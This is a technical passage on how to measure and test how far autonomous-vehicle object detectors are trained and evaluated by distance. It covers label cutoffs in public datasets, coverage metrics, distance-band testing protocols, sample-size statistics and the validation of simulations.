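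Counting training examples by their height in pixels doesn't show which distances in metres the data covers. Pedestrians filmed at 30 m through a short lens may be the same height in pixels as pedestrians filmed at 110 m through a long one. The examples from 30 m can help a detector recognise small figures, but they don't train it to estimate that a figure is 110 m away.

### Finding where the labels stop

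In real traffic, the number of visible objects declines gradually with distance, but annotation rules and software limits produce sudden drops. To find these drops, the developer plots the number of labels by distance, in steps of about 5 m, and then by pixel height and by number of lidar points. A sudden drop at one distance suggests a limit in the lidar or the software. If labels disappear below a certain pixel height at any distance, the annotators were probably told to skip small objects. A drop just below five lidar points suggests a filter like the one Gupta's team found in their software.

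For a more sensitive check, the developer can use object identities to find the distance at which each approaching car is first labeled. Cars come into view at many different distances, around bends and from behind other vehicles. If most of the first labels fall between 74 and 76 m, the labels stop at about that distance, even though the cars were visible from farther away.

The developer then has to check frames from beyond that distance for unlabelled objects, which would count as background in training. It is also worth repeating the count on the data as it leaves the training software, after all filters have run.

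Labels can also have the wrong distance. Diviš and colleagues fitted a curve to the size of the boxes at each distance and flagged boxes that were too large for it. Together with checks for impossible sizes and heavily overlapping boxes, this flagged 4,742 labels in nuScenes and 6,935 in Waymo, which has more than eight times as many boxes. Their curve is exponential, although an object's area in the image falls with the square of the distance. A developer who knows the focal length can instead calculate each object's real height with the projection formula H = h × d / f, where h is the box height in pixels, d is the distance and f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 60 pixels high with a labelled distance of 100 m corresponds to an object 3 m tall. If that object is labelled as a pedestrian, either the box or the distance is wrong.

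### How far the public datasets reach

A dataset's description usually gives its nominal range, the distance to the farthest labels or measurements. For training, the developer needs to know the well-populated range, the distance within which every band contains enough separate objects of each class. This can be much shorter than the nominal range.

| Dataset | Effective range, according to Ghilotti and colleagues | Distance within which 99.9% of boxes lie, according to Fent and colleagues | Labels beyond 93 m, according to Diviš and colleagues |
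|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 70 m | 91 m | none |
| nuScenes | 100 m | 141 m | 6 pedestrians, 2,464 vehicles |
| Waymo | 100 m | 80 m | none |
| Argoverse 2 | 250 m | 214 m | not examined |
| MAN TruckScenes | 226 m | 226 m | not examined |
| TruckDrive | 400 m | not examined | not examined |

The columns disagree because they measure different things. Fent's percentile is the clearest of the published figures, but it is still little help in judging which distances have plenty of labels. One in a thousand nuScenes boxes, or about 1,400 of 1.4 million, lies beyond 141 m. Diviš and colleagues found only six pedestrian labels beyond 93 m in the front-camera images. Because nuScenes has 40 labelled frames per scene, all six could belong to one person, and the 2,464 vehicle labels could come from as few as 62 vehicles.

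Diviš's team also examined three other datasets. Beyond 93 m, ONCE had no labels, A2D2 had four, all of vehicles, and Lyft Level 5 had 1,574 vehicle labels and 55 pedestrian labels. The team concludes that none of the six datasets contains enough information for safe motorway driving. This seems right, and the counts would be even lower if the distance included reaction time. But the datasets were not badly made. According to Ghilotti and colleagues, speeds in urban datasets stay below 75 km/h. A car at that speed needs only 41 m to stop on a dry road, and all six datasets have labels well beyond that.

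Argoverse 2 has a long nominal range, but Ghilotti and colleagues report that the number of labelled objects in nuScenes, Waymo and Argoverse drops sharply after 80 m. In TruckDrive, the number declines gradually out to 400 m, so TruckDrive probably has plenty of labelled objects over a longer range than the other five datasets in the table. A developer would still have to count its pedestrians and cyclists separately, since most of its sequences come from highways.

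Benchmarks often score detectors over a shorter range than the labels cover. The nuScenes evaluation stops at 50 m and the TruckScenes evaluation at 150 m, so a good score on either cannot show that a detector works across the full labeled range.

The test data usually has the same gaps as the training data. Fent's team used an optimisation program to divide 747 scenes into training, validation and test sets. Eight of its twelve goals were to keep the mix of classes, weather, light and other tags similar across the sets, and none concerned distance. Matching the sets makes comparisons between detectors fair, but a condition that is rare in the training set will also be rare in the test set.

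### Coverage as a percentage

With more conditions, the grid soon becomes too large to fill. Twenty conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. Software testers faced the same problem, and the measure they use, which Kuhn and colleagues developed, is t-way combinatorial coverage:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ is the set of all possible combinations of t values from different conditions, Dᵗ is the set of those that occur in the dataset D, and the bars denote the number of elements.

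The invented dataset covers all 15 single values and all 80 pairs. It covers 177 of the 180 triples, or 98.3%; the three missing triples combine pedestrian and night with each of the three far bands. For all four conditions together, it covers 138 of 144 combinations, or 95.8%. A developer who checks only pairs would miss the gap, and one who checks triples could easily take 98.3% for a good result, so the list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage.

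Testers of ordinary software can often stop at combinations of two or three factors, because experience has shown that interactions between a few factors cause nearly all failures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, warn that faults in learned models, unlike those in ordinary software, may not recur reliably, so a single example of a combination may not be an adequate test.

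The measure also treats every possible combination as equally relevant, including ones the vehicle will never meet. Lanus and colleagues therefore developed a version that compares two datasets with each other, called set difference combinatorial coverage:

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|.

This measure is the share of combinations in a set of road recordings, T, that are missing from the training data, S. Suppose a month of driving produces 120 of the 180 triples, and only two of them, pedestrians at night at 60–80 m and at 80–100 m, are missing from the training data. The 3-way value is then 2/120, or 1.7%, and annotators should next label the recordings that contain those two triples. However, the comparison cannot reveal a combination that is missing from both datasets.

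Both measures count a combination as covered if it occurs once. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, instead set a required number of examples for each combination. For every choice of k conditions and every combination c of their values, let n(c) be the number of examples in the dataset and w(c) the required number. The coverage is

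Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c).

Capping each cell's count at the target prevents a surplus of easy examples from making up for a shortage of difficult ones. If the developer wants 100 pedestrians in each of the table's 18 cells for distance and light, the capped counts total 1,100 out of 1,800, or 61%. Counting the cells that contain any pedestrians would give 15 out of 18, or 83%.

Cheng's team avoid setting thousands of numbers by hand by giving each value a weight and normally multiplying the weights to get the number of examples needed. With weights of 5 for pedestrians, 4 for night and 5 for a far distance band, the dataset needs 100 pedestrians at night in that band. If cars have a weight of 1, it needs 20 cars in the same conditions. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the method doesn't show that 100 pedestrians are enough.

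Cheng's method also lets experts exclude combinations they consider impossible, which keeps the total manageable but can hide a real danger. For example, a rule that there are no pedestrians on motorways would exclude a driver standing next to a broken-down car from the count.

### Conditions that nobody listed

All these percentages depend on which conditions are listed. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, found that a dataset of railway scenes covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%. The weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the lack of fog did not lower this figure. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the score of a model that marks the track in each image fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Part of this drop must come from the fog hiding the track.

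Cody's team tested how well coverage predicts errors when the relevant condition is missing from the list. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15° to 90°. They described each image by the digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, and how much ink it contained. None of these describes rotation, and in early experiments coverage computed from them did not correlate with the error.

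They then added a learned factor, each image's region on a map. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, placed the images on the map, which they divided into 25 regions. An image now counted as covered if the training data contained every pair of its four values. At a rotation of 45°, the recognition network identified 49% of the covered images and 18% of the others. At 90°, it identified 21% and 9%.

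An uncovered pair was therefore a useful sign of a difficult image, but the network still failed on four out of five covered images at 90°. Coverage was less useful as a measure of the whole dataset. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues emphasise a correlation with the opposite quantity, the share of pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones, which rose from 4% to 28%. A developer who wants to know what the training data lacks needs the first share instead.

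The experiment supports an obvious objection to condition grids, that a network may respond to something no engineer thought to name. In driving, for example, the depth network failed to detect a fridge until it had a shadow, and few people would list "has a shadow underneath" as a condition.

### Coverage in the model's own features

One answer to this objection is to measure coverage in the network's internal features, the numbers that its layers compute from an input. The simplest version uses the distance to the nearest training examples. The developer runs the detector on the training data and stores the features of every labelled object. For a new object x with features z(x), the score is the average distance to the k most similar stored examples,

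s(x) = (1/k) × Σ ‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖.

A high score means that the training data contains little that resembles the input, whether or not anyone has a name for the difference.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo developed a related measure called surprise adequacy, based on the idea that good test inputs should be surprising compared with the training data. One version, which *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) summarises, estimates the density of training examples in the feature space. An input in a sparse region has a low likelihood p(z(x)) and a high surprise, −log p(z(x)). Another version divides the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the same class by the distance from that example to the nearest one of a different class. An input is surprising under this version if it is far from its own class relative to the gap between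 classes.

Neuron coverage measures something else, namely how much of the network a set of inputs activates. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test runs. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, because almost any input runs the same lines of code. If N is the number of neurons and T the set of test inputs, neuron coverage is

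NC = (number of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input in T) / N.

The 10,000 test images of the MNIST digits activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several later versions of neuron coverage that measure each neuron's output in more detail. One divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the test inputs reach. Another counts the neurons whose outputs fall outside that range on the test inputs. The second is more relevant for finding gaps in training data because it detects outputs that did not occur in training.

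### Whether these measures predict failures

The evidence that neuron coverage is a good measure of a test set is poor. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) changed attack algorithms, which alter an image until the network misclassifies it, so that they also raised neuron coverage. The test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer errors, their images looked less natural, and the network's wrong answers were concentrated on fewer classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal.

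*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for why earlier searches for higher coverage found errors. These criteria divide the space of possible inputs into very fine parts. Images altered to fool the network exist almost everywhere in that space, while natural images are sparse. The searches may therefore have found errors because they looked for inputs that fool the network, and the coverage itself may have contributed little.

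Cody and colleagues present their digit experiment as a refutation of this criticism, but they measured coverage of the data, using three simple factors and an autoencoder, rather than the activity of neurons in the classifier. Their results give some support for measuring coverage on the data but have little bearing on neuron coverage.

Sahu and Carlan generated artificial images of stop signs to fill in the missing patterns of neuron activity. The network missed 98% of the signs in these images, compared with 3% in the original test set. The images may have revealed a weakness of the network, or they may no longer have resembled anything a vehicle could meet, and the miss rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

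Researchers are still arguing about newer criteria. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026) critically reviews a criterion based on how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, rather than on each neuron separately. Kim and Yoo, who helped develop surprise adequacy, contributed to the review.

Measures that compare new inputs with the training data have somewhat better support. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that coverage predicts errors better when it uses learned features that place similar examples close together. This agrees with the digit experiment, where coverage was useless until Cody's team added a learned factor. But both results are for classifiers, which assign a label to a whole image, and neither shows that coverage would identify the distance at which a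 vehicle's detector begins to fail.

Feature measures can fail to flag distant objects that the training data doesn't cover. If the training labels stopped at 40 m, the detector may have learned to treat a car at 70 m as background. Its features for that car may then resemble those for empty road, which is very common in the training data. The distance in feature space to the nearest training example would be small, so the measure would give no warning about a car that the detector misses. Comparing the car only with labelled objects avoids this, but the developer then has to know that there is a car.

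Feature measures are also hard to connect to a requirement. A safety engineer can require recordings of 100 pedestrians at night between 60 and 80 m, and a recording team can film them, but the team can't set out to film inputs with a surprise above 12, and braking formulas don't use such a number. The values also change whenever the developer retrains the network. Cheng and colleagues argue that coverage of a network's internal structure is unlikely to be of much direct benefit as long as no one can say what an individual neuron means.

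It makes sense to use features to improve the list of conditions. In a grid cell that seems well filled, such as cars by day at 40 to 60 m, the developer looks at the road recordings with the highest feature distances. If many of them show car transporters or wet roads with reflections, the developer can add that condition to the list and count again. This finds only differences that people can recognise in the images, but they couldn't write a requirement for any others.

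### From a gap to new data

An empty cell and a poor result call for different responses. Moustafa and colleagues speak of a data gap if there are too few examples to estimate how well the model performs under some condition, and of a confirmed performance gap if there are enough examples and the model does badly on them. They consider performance under a condition o acceptable if

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α,

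where s is the model's score, τ the target and α the accepted uncertainty. In the invented dataset, pedestrians at night beyond 60 m are a data gap, because with no examples the developer cannot estimate s at all. If the detector had trained on 500 such pedestrians and still missed most of them, more of the same data would be less likely to help, and the cause might be lost information or the model's architecture.

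Moustafa's team also distinguish three kinds of gap. A whole condition can be rare, a class can be rare within a condition, or the examples of that class can look too similar. The last kind does not show up in a grid. For example, the 35 pedestrians at 40 to 60 m at night might all be wearing reflective vests because they were filmed at a roadworks site.

The developer has to look at each condition separately, because a total risk that weights conditions by how often they occur can hide failures in rare ones, just as overall recall can. Some researchers write that even small errors in rare conditions can significantly raise the overall risk, but their formula uses this weighting and so does not support the claim.

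Collecting data more or less at random captures rare combinations of distance and conditions very slowly. Abbaspour and colleagues describe data collection as a series of decisions that should cover as many required combinations as possible in the fewest kilometres. A team that lacks data on pedestrians at night would drive at night, on roads where people walk, and stop recording ordinary daytime traffic. Cheng and colleagues use an optimisation program to propose the next scenario that would add most to the coverage. Sahu and Carlan warn that people have to check such proposals, because a program may suggest implausible combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

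The vehicle fleet has often already recorded the missing data, but nobody has labelled it. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses set difference coverage to decide which unlabelled examples annotators should label first. This works well for conditions that the developer can read from the recording, such as time of day or speed. It is harder for distance, because finding unlabelled pedestrians beyond 60 m requires a detector that can already detect them at that range. If the vehicle detects a pedestrian at 50 m as it approaches, however, annotators can use the object track to find that person in earlier frames and add labels at 60, 80 and 100 m.

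Staged recordings on a closed road can fill the remaining cells, but they add fewer independent examples than the number of boxes suggests. If ten volunteers walk in front of a parked vehicle for an hour and annotators label two frames per second, the recording could produce 72,000 boxes. The dataset would gain only ten more people, all recorded on the same road on the same night.

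## Testing a detector distance by distance

A score averaged over all distances can be higher for the detector that is worse at long range. Suppose a test set has 9,500 objects within 60 m and 500 farther away. A detector that finds 95% of the near objects and 10% of the far ones finds 9,025 + 50 = 9,075 of the 10,000 objects, an overall recall of 90.75%. Another detector that finds 96% of the near objects and none of the far ones has an overall recall of 91.2%, so a developer who goes by the overall score would choose it.

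Computing recall separately for each distance band shows the distances at which a detector fails. This works only if the test set contains enough labeled distant objects that differ from the objects in the training data.

### Why the test set often repeats the gap

Developers often split one collection of recordings at random into a training set and a test set. The test set then has the same gaps as the training set. If the labels stop at 75 m in both, the score leaves out every car the detector misses beyond that distance.

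A random split also puts nearly identical frames into both sets. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured how much this can raise a score. They trained a 2D detector, YOLOv7, on five driving sequences from the Cirrus dataset, and it reached 48.6% mAP on two others, recorded in different places. When they replaced training images with copies of test images, the mAP rose to 59.5% with a tenth of the test images copied and to 83.5% with all of them. Exact copies probably help a detector more than neighbouring frames would. But when the team divided KITTI's labelled images into training and test sets, 851 pairs of images, one from each set, had identical perceptual hashes, which are short codes that match when two images look almost the same.

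Splitting the data by whole drives avoids most of this, and separating places as well is safer. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research showing that the training and test sets of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 often cover the same places, and that models that draw road maps scored much lower when the two sets covered different places. Detectors' scores may drop less, since traffic changes between visits. Abrecht and colleagues cite Cityscapes as a dataset that assigns each city to a single set. They also warn that information leaks out of a test set when developers evaluate one model after another on it, and suggest a separate set that developers never see.

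*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten engineers at a carmaker understand data leakage. Machine-learning engineers mostly saw it as a matter of splitting data, while design and verification engineers thought about how well the data represents real driving. A test by distance needs both a proper split and representative data, because a test set can be completely separate from the training data and still contain no pedestrians beyond 60 m at night.

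Benchmark rules can exclude distant objects even when they are labelled. The nuScenes evaluation counts cars, trucks and buses only within 50 m, pedestrians and motorcycles within 40 m, and traffic cones within 30 m. It also excludes every object with no lidar points. Gupta and colleagues found that about 15% of the labelled objects in nuScenes, and almost half of those beyond 50 m, have no lidar points. They estimate that about a third of these objects were unobstructed, so a camera might still capture them. When they added the unobstructed objects back to the test, average precision for cars between 50 and 80 m fell from 45.9% to 35.2% for the camera detector and from 28.5% to 20.5% for the lidar detector.

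Minimum box sizes have a similar effect. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, ignoring boxes less than 15 pixels high excludes every 1.7 m pedestrian beyond 113 m.

### A test protocol

The tester chooses distance bands to cover the required range. If that range is 118 m, the six 20 m bands used to count the training data are enough, plus at least one band beyond 120 m to measure the margin. Narrower bands are worth the effort around the distance where the training labels stop. If the labels end at 75 m and recall falls from 90% to 20% between 70 and 80 m, missing labels are the likely cause, because the signal weakens gradually with distance and would probably not cause such a sharp drop. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* used 10 m bands.

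Diviš and colleagues propose test subsets that contain only objects beyond the braking distance for a given speed, so each score corresponds to a kind of road. They then average the scores into a single number, "automotive mAP", but the separate scores are more useful because the average can hide a failure on one kind of road. For example, APs of 90% for city, 80% for country road and 10% for motorway average 60%.

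In each band, the tester measures recall, position error and false detections at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use. If a car stands at 110 m and the detector puts its box at 75 m, a strict count would include a miss in one band and a false detection in another. The tester can avoid this by first matching boxes to objects using their direction from the vehicle or their overlap in the image, then recording the distance error with its sign. Overestimates and underestimates of distance need separate averages, because a box 10 m too far away and one 10 m too near would otherwise cancel out.

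False detections are best reported per hour of driving, because precision depends on how many real objects are present. Suppose a detector outputs ten false boxes an hour between 100 and 120 m. Its precision is 99% on a busy road where it correctly finds 990 objects an hour in that band, but 50% on a quiet road where it finds ten, even though the false boxes could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily just as often. AP also depends on the number of real objects, so it can be lower in a far band partly because few objects are there.

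The tester then divides each band by class, light and weather, using the same grid as for the training data. Combinations without test objects should appear in the results as untested. If the tester leaves them out, a reader may assume the detector passed them.

Some of the test objects should be farther away than anything in the training data, because the vehicle will encounter cars at those distances. A test that stops where the training labels end can't show whether the detector misses cars beyond that point or reports them at the wrong distance.

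Finally, the tester follows each object as the vehicle approaches it and records the distance at which the detector first finds the object and the distance at which detection becomes stable, meaning that any later gaps are short enough for the tracker to bridge. Suppose a detector first finds a car at 140 m, loses it between 120 and 85 m, and then keeps it. At constant speed, it finds the car in 75% of the frames from 140 m onward. But the vehicle needs a stable detection by 118 m and gets one only at 85 m. The share of objects with a stable detection by the required distance is therefore a better safety measure than recall per frame.

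*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applies a similar idea to staged drives towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, the stopping distance was 19 m. The predictions at first agreed that there was no sign, and the sign was detected too late for the car to stop safely. Agreement between predictions therefore does not prove that the road is clear.

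### The two-model comparison

Results by distance show where a detector fails, but not why. To find out how much of the failure comes from missing examples, the developer trains one model, A, on labels at all distances and another, B, on near labels only. Both have the same architecture and training settings, and the developer tests both on the same near and far objects. The gap between near and far scores for model B then splits into three parts:

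B_near − B_far = (B_near − A_near) + (A_near − A_far) + (A_far − B_far).

The first part, B_near − A_near, is the effect on near objects of leaving the distant labels out of training. The middle part, A_near − A_far, measures how much harder distant objects are for this sensor and architecture when training includes them. The last part, A_far − B_far, measures the effect of the missing labels on distant objects, because the sensor and the test objects are identical. For FCOS3D in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the three parts are 0.6, 11.7 and 33.3 points, respectively.

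*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for studying distribution shift, applies the same logic to many kinds of data. In one comparison, it trains a model on a mixture of data from the original and new conditions, then tests it on the new ones. This keeps researchers from mistaking the difficulty of the test set for an effect of unfamiliar data.

Model B has fewer labels in total, so the developer can train a third model with the same number of labels removed at random distances to test whether the smaller number alone affects the results. Ideally, the developer also trains a version of B whose loss function ignores the unlabelled distant objects. Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a two-point difference between models means little if repeated runs of the same model differ by three.

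If both models do badly at long range, the sensor or architecture may be the limit, or model A may still have had too few distant examples. Retraining A with half of its distant labels helps to distinguish these explanations. A clear drop in long-range recall means that recall was still rising with the amount of data, so more labels would probably help. If recall hardly changes, more labels of the same kind probably won't help.

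The comparison requires labelled objects at the distances tested. A developer whose labels end at 80 m can train only on those up to 40 m and test between 40 and 80 m, much as Yang's team did. This shows how the architecture generally performs at distances missing from its training data, but it doesn't replace a test beyond 80 m.

### How many test objects are enough

If a detector's true recall is r, the probability that it finds all of n independent objects is rⁿ. To support a claim of at least 99% recall with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a detector with a recall of only 99% would pass without a miss at most 5% of the time:

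0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The tester therefore needs to test 299 objects without a miss. With one miss the number rises to 473, and with two to 628. A claim of 90% recall needs only 29 objects without a miss, and one of 99.9% needs 2,995. The tester has to choose the number of objects in advance, because adding objects after a miss until the result looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high.

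These numbers refer to separate objects, not frames. If the detector misses a car because it is dark and partly hidden, it will probably miss it in the next frame too. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between results for the same object. With m frames of each object and N frames in total, the effective number of independent observations is about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

For 320 frames of eight cars, with 40 frames of each car and a correlation of 0.9 between frames of the same car, the effective sample size is about nine. A detector that misses one car in ten has a 43% chance of finding all eight, so 320 frames without a miss are weak evidence of high recall. Different cars can also share a cause of failure, for example if the team filmed all of them on one wet evening with a dirty lens.

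Collecting enough objects soon becomes impractical for rare combinations of conditions. The grid used for the training data has 144 cells, so testing 299 objects in each would require 43,056. If a test vehicle meets one pedestrian beyond 60 m per ten hours of night driving, it needs about 3,000 hours to collect 299. With only four such pedestrians, detecting all of them would show only that recall is at least 47% at 95% confidence, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05.

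A tester can combine cells if there is good evidence that the difference between them, such as light level for a lidar, doesn't affect the detector. Otherwise the tester can stage the situation, accept a weaker claim, or keep the vehicle out of those conditions. When many cells are tested, some may pass by luck. If the true recall were exactly 99% in all 144 cells, about seven would pass this way.

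### Perception Characteristics Distance

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose to summarise a detector by the farthest distance at which it is still reliable. For each image they multiply the IoU of the detector's box by its confidence, which gives a quality score y between 0 and 1. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is then

PCD = max { x : P(y > y_min at distance x) > p_min },

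where the user chooses the minimum quality y_min and the minimum probability p_min.

To estimate the probability, Jiang's team fit a smooth curve to the scores, which gives the mean μ at each distance. They then find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes significantly, and compute a standard deviation σ for each stretch between them. If the scores are normally distributed, a p_min of 0.9 requires μ − 1.28σ to exceed y_min. With a mean of 0.6 and a y_min of 0.4, the detector passes if σ is 0.1 but fails if σ is 0.3. A detector with steady scores therefore gets a longer PCD than an erratic one with the same mean. The average PCD, or aPCD, is the PCD averaged over many values of both thresholds.

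The team recorded 1,231 images on the Virginia Smart Road, a test track with towers that produce artificial rain. The images show a red car and a dummy pedestrian at 4 to 250 m, in dry daylight, in rain by day, and in rain at night with and without streetlights. The paper gives the rainfall as 64 mm per hour in one passage and as 20 and 40 mm per hour in another. The team ran five detectors and five segmentation models, which outline objects pixel by pixel, on the images. None of the models had been trained on these images.

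| Detector | Dry daylight | Rainy daylight | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 30 m | 34 m |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | 24 m | 32 m |
| DyHead | 71 m | 66 m | 22 m | 37 m |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | 37 m | 34 m |

*Average PCD for the car, from Jiang and colleagues.*

Of the five detectors, Deformable DETR had the longest distance in dry daylight and the shortest in rain at night, while GLIP went from last to first. Someone choosing a detector from the dry daylight results would therefore have picked the worst one for a rainy night. There were no images of dry nights, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from darkness alone. For the pedestrian, the detectors' aPCD was only 14 to 27 m even in dry daylight, and all five segmentation models had an aPCD of zero in rain at night.

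Jiang and colleagues found that models with a long aPCD also did well on ordinary metrics in 11 of the 16 experiments. The other five are the main argument for using aPCD. For the car on a rainy night, for example, DyHead had a higher AP than GLIP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (36.2% against 28.8%), but GLIP's detection scores were higher and steadier over distance, and its aPCD was 37 m against DyHead's 22 m.

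The measure has two weaknesses that a safety case would have to address. Because the formula takes the farthest distance that passes, a detector that fails between 60 and 70 m and recovers at 80 m gets a PCD of at least 80 m. For a vehicle, the relevant distance is the nearest one at which the detector fails. Confidence scores also aren't comparable between models. RTMDet, a segmentation model, had a slightly higher AP than Mask R-CNN for the car in dry daylight, but its aPCD was 43 m against 90 m, perhaps because its confidence scores are generally lower. A developer would choose a lower threshold for such a model.

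Jiang's team suggest lower thresholds for emergency braking, where missing a pedestrian is worse than a doubtful detection. Their test can't measure how many false detections this would add, because it keeps only the highest-scoring box of the right class in each image and doesn't count false detections. It also uses only one car and one dummy, so it can't show how recall varies between cars or between people, however many images there are. Reporting a distance is still a good idea, because a developer can compare it directly with a stopping distance. If the test used several hundred different objects and counted false detections, it would measure something close to the stable detection distance in the protocol above.

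### Weighting objects by distance

A score can also weight objects by distance. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) weights them by the inverse cube of their distance, so a car at 100 m counts a thousandth as much as one at 10 m. This suits slow driving, where near objects matter most. On a motorway it makes the averaging problem far worse, because a detector could miss every distant car without visibly changing its score.

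*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compares ordinary scores and scores weighted by inverse distance with a simulated car's collisions and driving performance. Comparing scores with driving outcomes is the right way to judge a weighting, but the result depends on the speeds in the simulation. Other scores weight objects by their danger. For example, the score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes speed and possible damage as well as distance.

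Giving each distance band the same weight is a simple alternative. In the example with 9,500 near and 500 far objects, this lowers the score from 90.75% to 52.5%. The lower score makes the failure hard to overlook, but the two separate recalls are easier to interpret.

### How much position error to tolerate far away

Like the long-range detection score, the test by Gupta and colleagues tolerates larger position errors for distant objects. The tolerance grows with distance d, either linearly as d / 12.5 or quadratically as

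0.25 + 0.0125 × d + 0.00125 × d².

Both formulas allow an error of 4 m at 50 m. At 80 m, the linear formula allows 6.4 m and the quadratic formula allows 9.25 m. The quadratic formula follows how errors grow when a system estimates distance from two cameras.

The choice of tolerance can reverse the ranking of two detectors. For cars between 50 and 80 m away in the scenes with reliable labels, the lidar detector had an AP of 19.2% and the camera detector 11.9% under the usual tolerances of 0.5 to 4 m. Under the linear tolerance, the lidar detector had 28.5% and the camera detector 45.9%. The camera detector found many more of the distant cars but located them less accurately.

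There are good reasons to relax the tolerance. Human drivers can't judge a distant car's position to within a metre either, but they manage by correcting their estimate as they approach. A planner can do the same if the detector finds the car well before the vehicle has to brake. Under a strict tolerance, a car detected in the wrong place also counts the same as a car missed entirely, so a developer can't tell whether to work on recognition or on distance estimates.

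But a vehicle can absorb a distance error only while it has more room than it needs to stop. If it needs 111 m, an overestimate of 9 m at 150 m does no harm as long as the detector corrects it in time. The same error at 111 m means an impact at about 40 km/h. Errors that change from frame to frame also distort the estimated speed at any distance. A tolerance based on the stopping distance would make more sense, with wide limits far beyond that distance and tight ones near it. It should also be stricter with boxes placed farther away than the object.

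Sideways errors need tight limits at every distance where the vehicle has to choose a lane. Gupta's team also tried an ellipse that allows half as much error sideways as lengthwise. At 70 m it still allows 4 m sideways, more than the width of a typical lane, so a detection that places a car in the next lane could count as correct. Even so, the camera detector's AP fell from 45.9% to 38.8%, while the lidar detector's did not change. Reporting recall under a generous tolerance, with lengthwise and sideways errors listed separately, avoids choosing a single formula.

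### Simulated and staged distant objects

A simulator can place any car at any distance and label it exactly, so it is an attractive source of distant test objects. But it is difficult to show that a detector behaves the same way on simulated images as on real ones. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues compared two sizes of the detector YOLOv8 on real recordings and matching simulations. Among five KITTI drives with simulated copies, one went through a busy intersection, and the larger detector's average precision was 50% on both versions. On a drive through a crowded street, it was 75% on the real version and 63% on the simulated one.

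The team also rebuilt a Dutch intersection in a game engine, with different weather and light.

| Condition | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 79% | 73% |
| Daylight, rain | 79% | 72% |
| Night | 76% | 56% |
| Night, rain | 61% | 59% |

*AP of the larger YOLOv8 detector, from Fokkinga and colleagues.*

The real and simulated scores for a rainy night are nearly the same, but for different reasons. On real images, darkness lowered the score by 3 points and rain at night lowered it by another 15. In the simulation, darkness lowered it by 17 points and rain made no further difference. A developer who had checked only the rainy night would have trusted a simulation that was wrong about both effects. The detectors often missed distant cars in the simulated night scenes. The real data had only 60 labelled frames per condition, so small differences in the table may be due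 to chance.

Labelling accounts for some of the disagreement. The simulator labels cars that are almost completely hidden, while human annotators skip many of them. The real version of the crowded KITTI street had 2,898 labelled vehicles and the simulated version had 5,327, even after the team removed boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high.

Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to validate a simulation without labelled real images. They compared how the detector's confidence changed with the vertical position of its boxes, which indicates distance, in real and simulated images. For the smaller detector in the crowded street, the confidence curves were similar, but its AP was 70% on real images and 55% on simulated ones. Similar confidence curves therefore do not show that the simulation predicts recall.

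The stop-sign study found that late detections and other failures in its staged runs resembled those in the CARLA simulator. This agreement was only qualitative, so it doesn't support the study's conclusion that the simulation accurately reflects real performance. Developers can use such a simulation to help choose which situations to test on the road. Before using it to estimate recall at 120 m, a developer should at least compare simulated and real recall in each distance band that has real labels. Simulated objects shouldn't count towards the 299 needed for a claim about real traffic.

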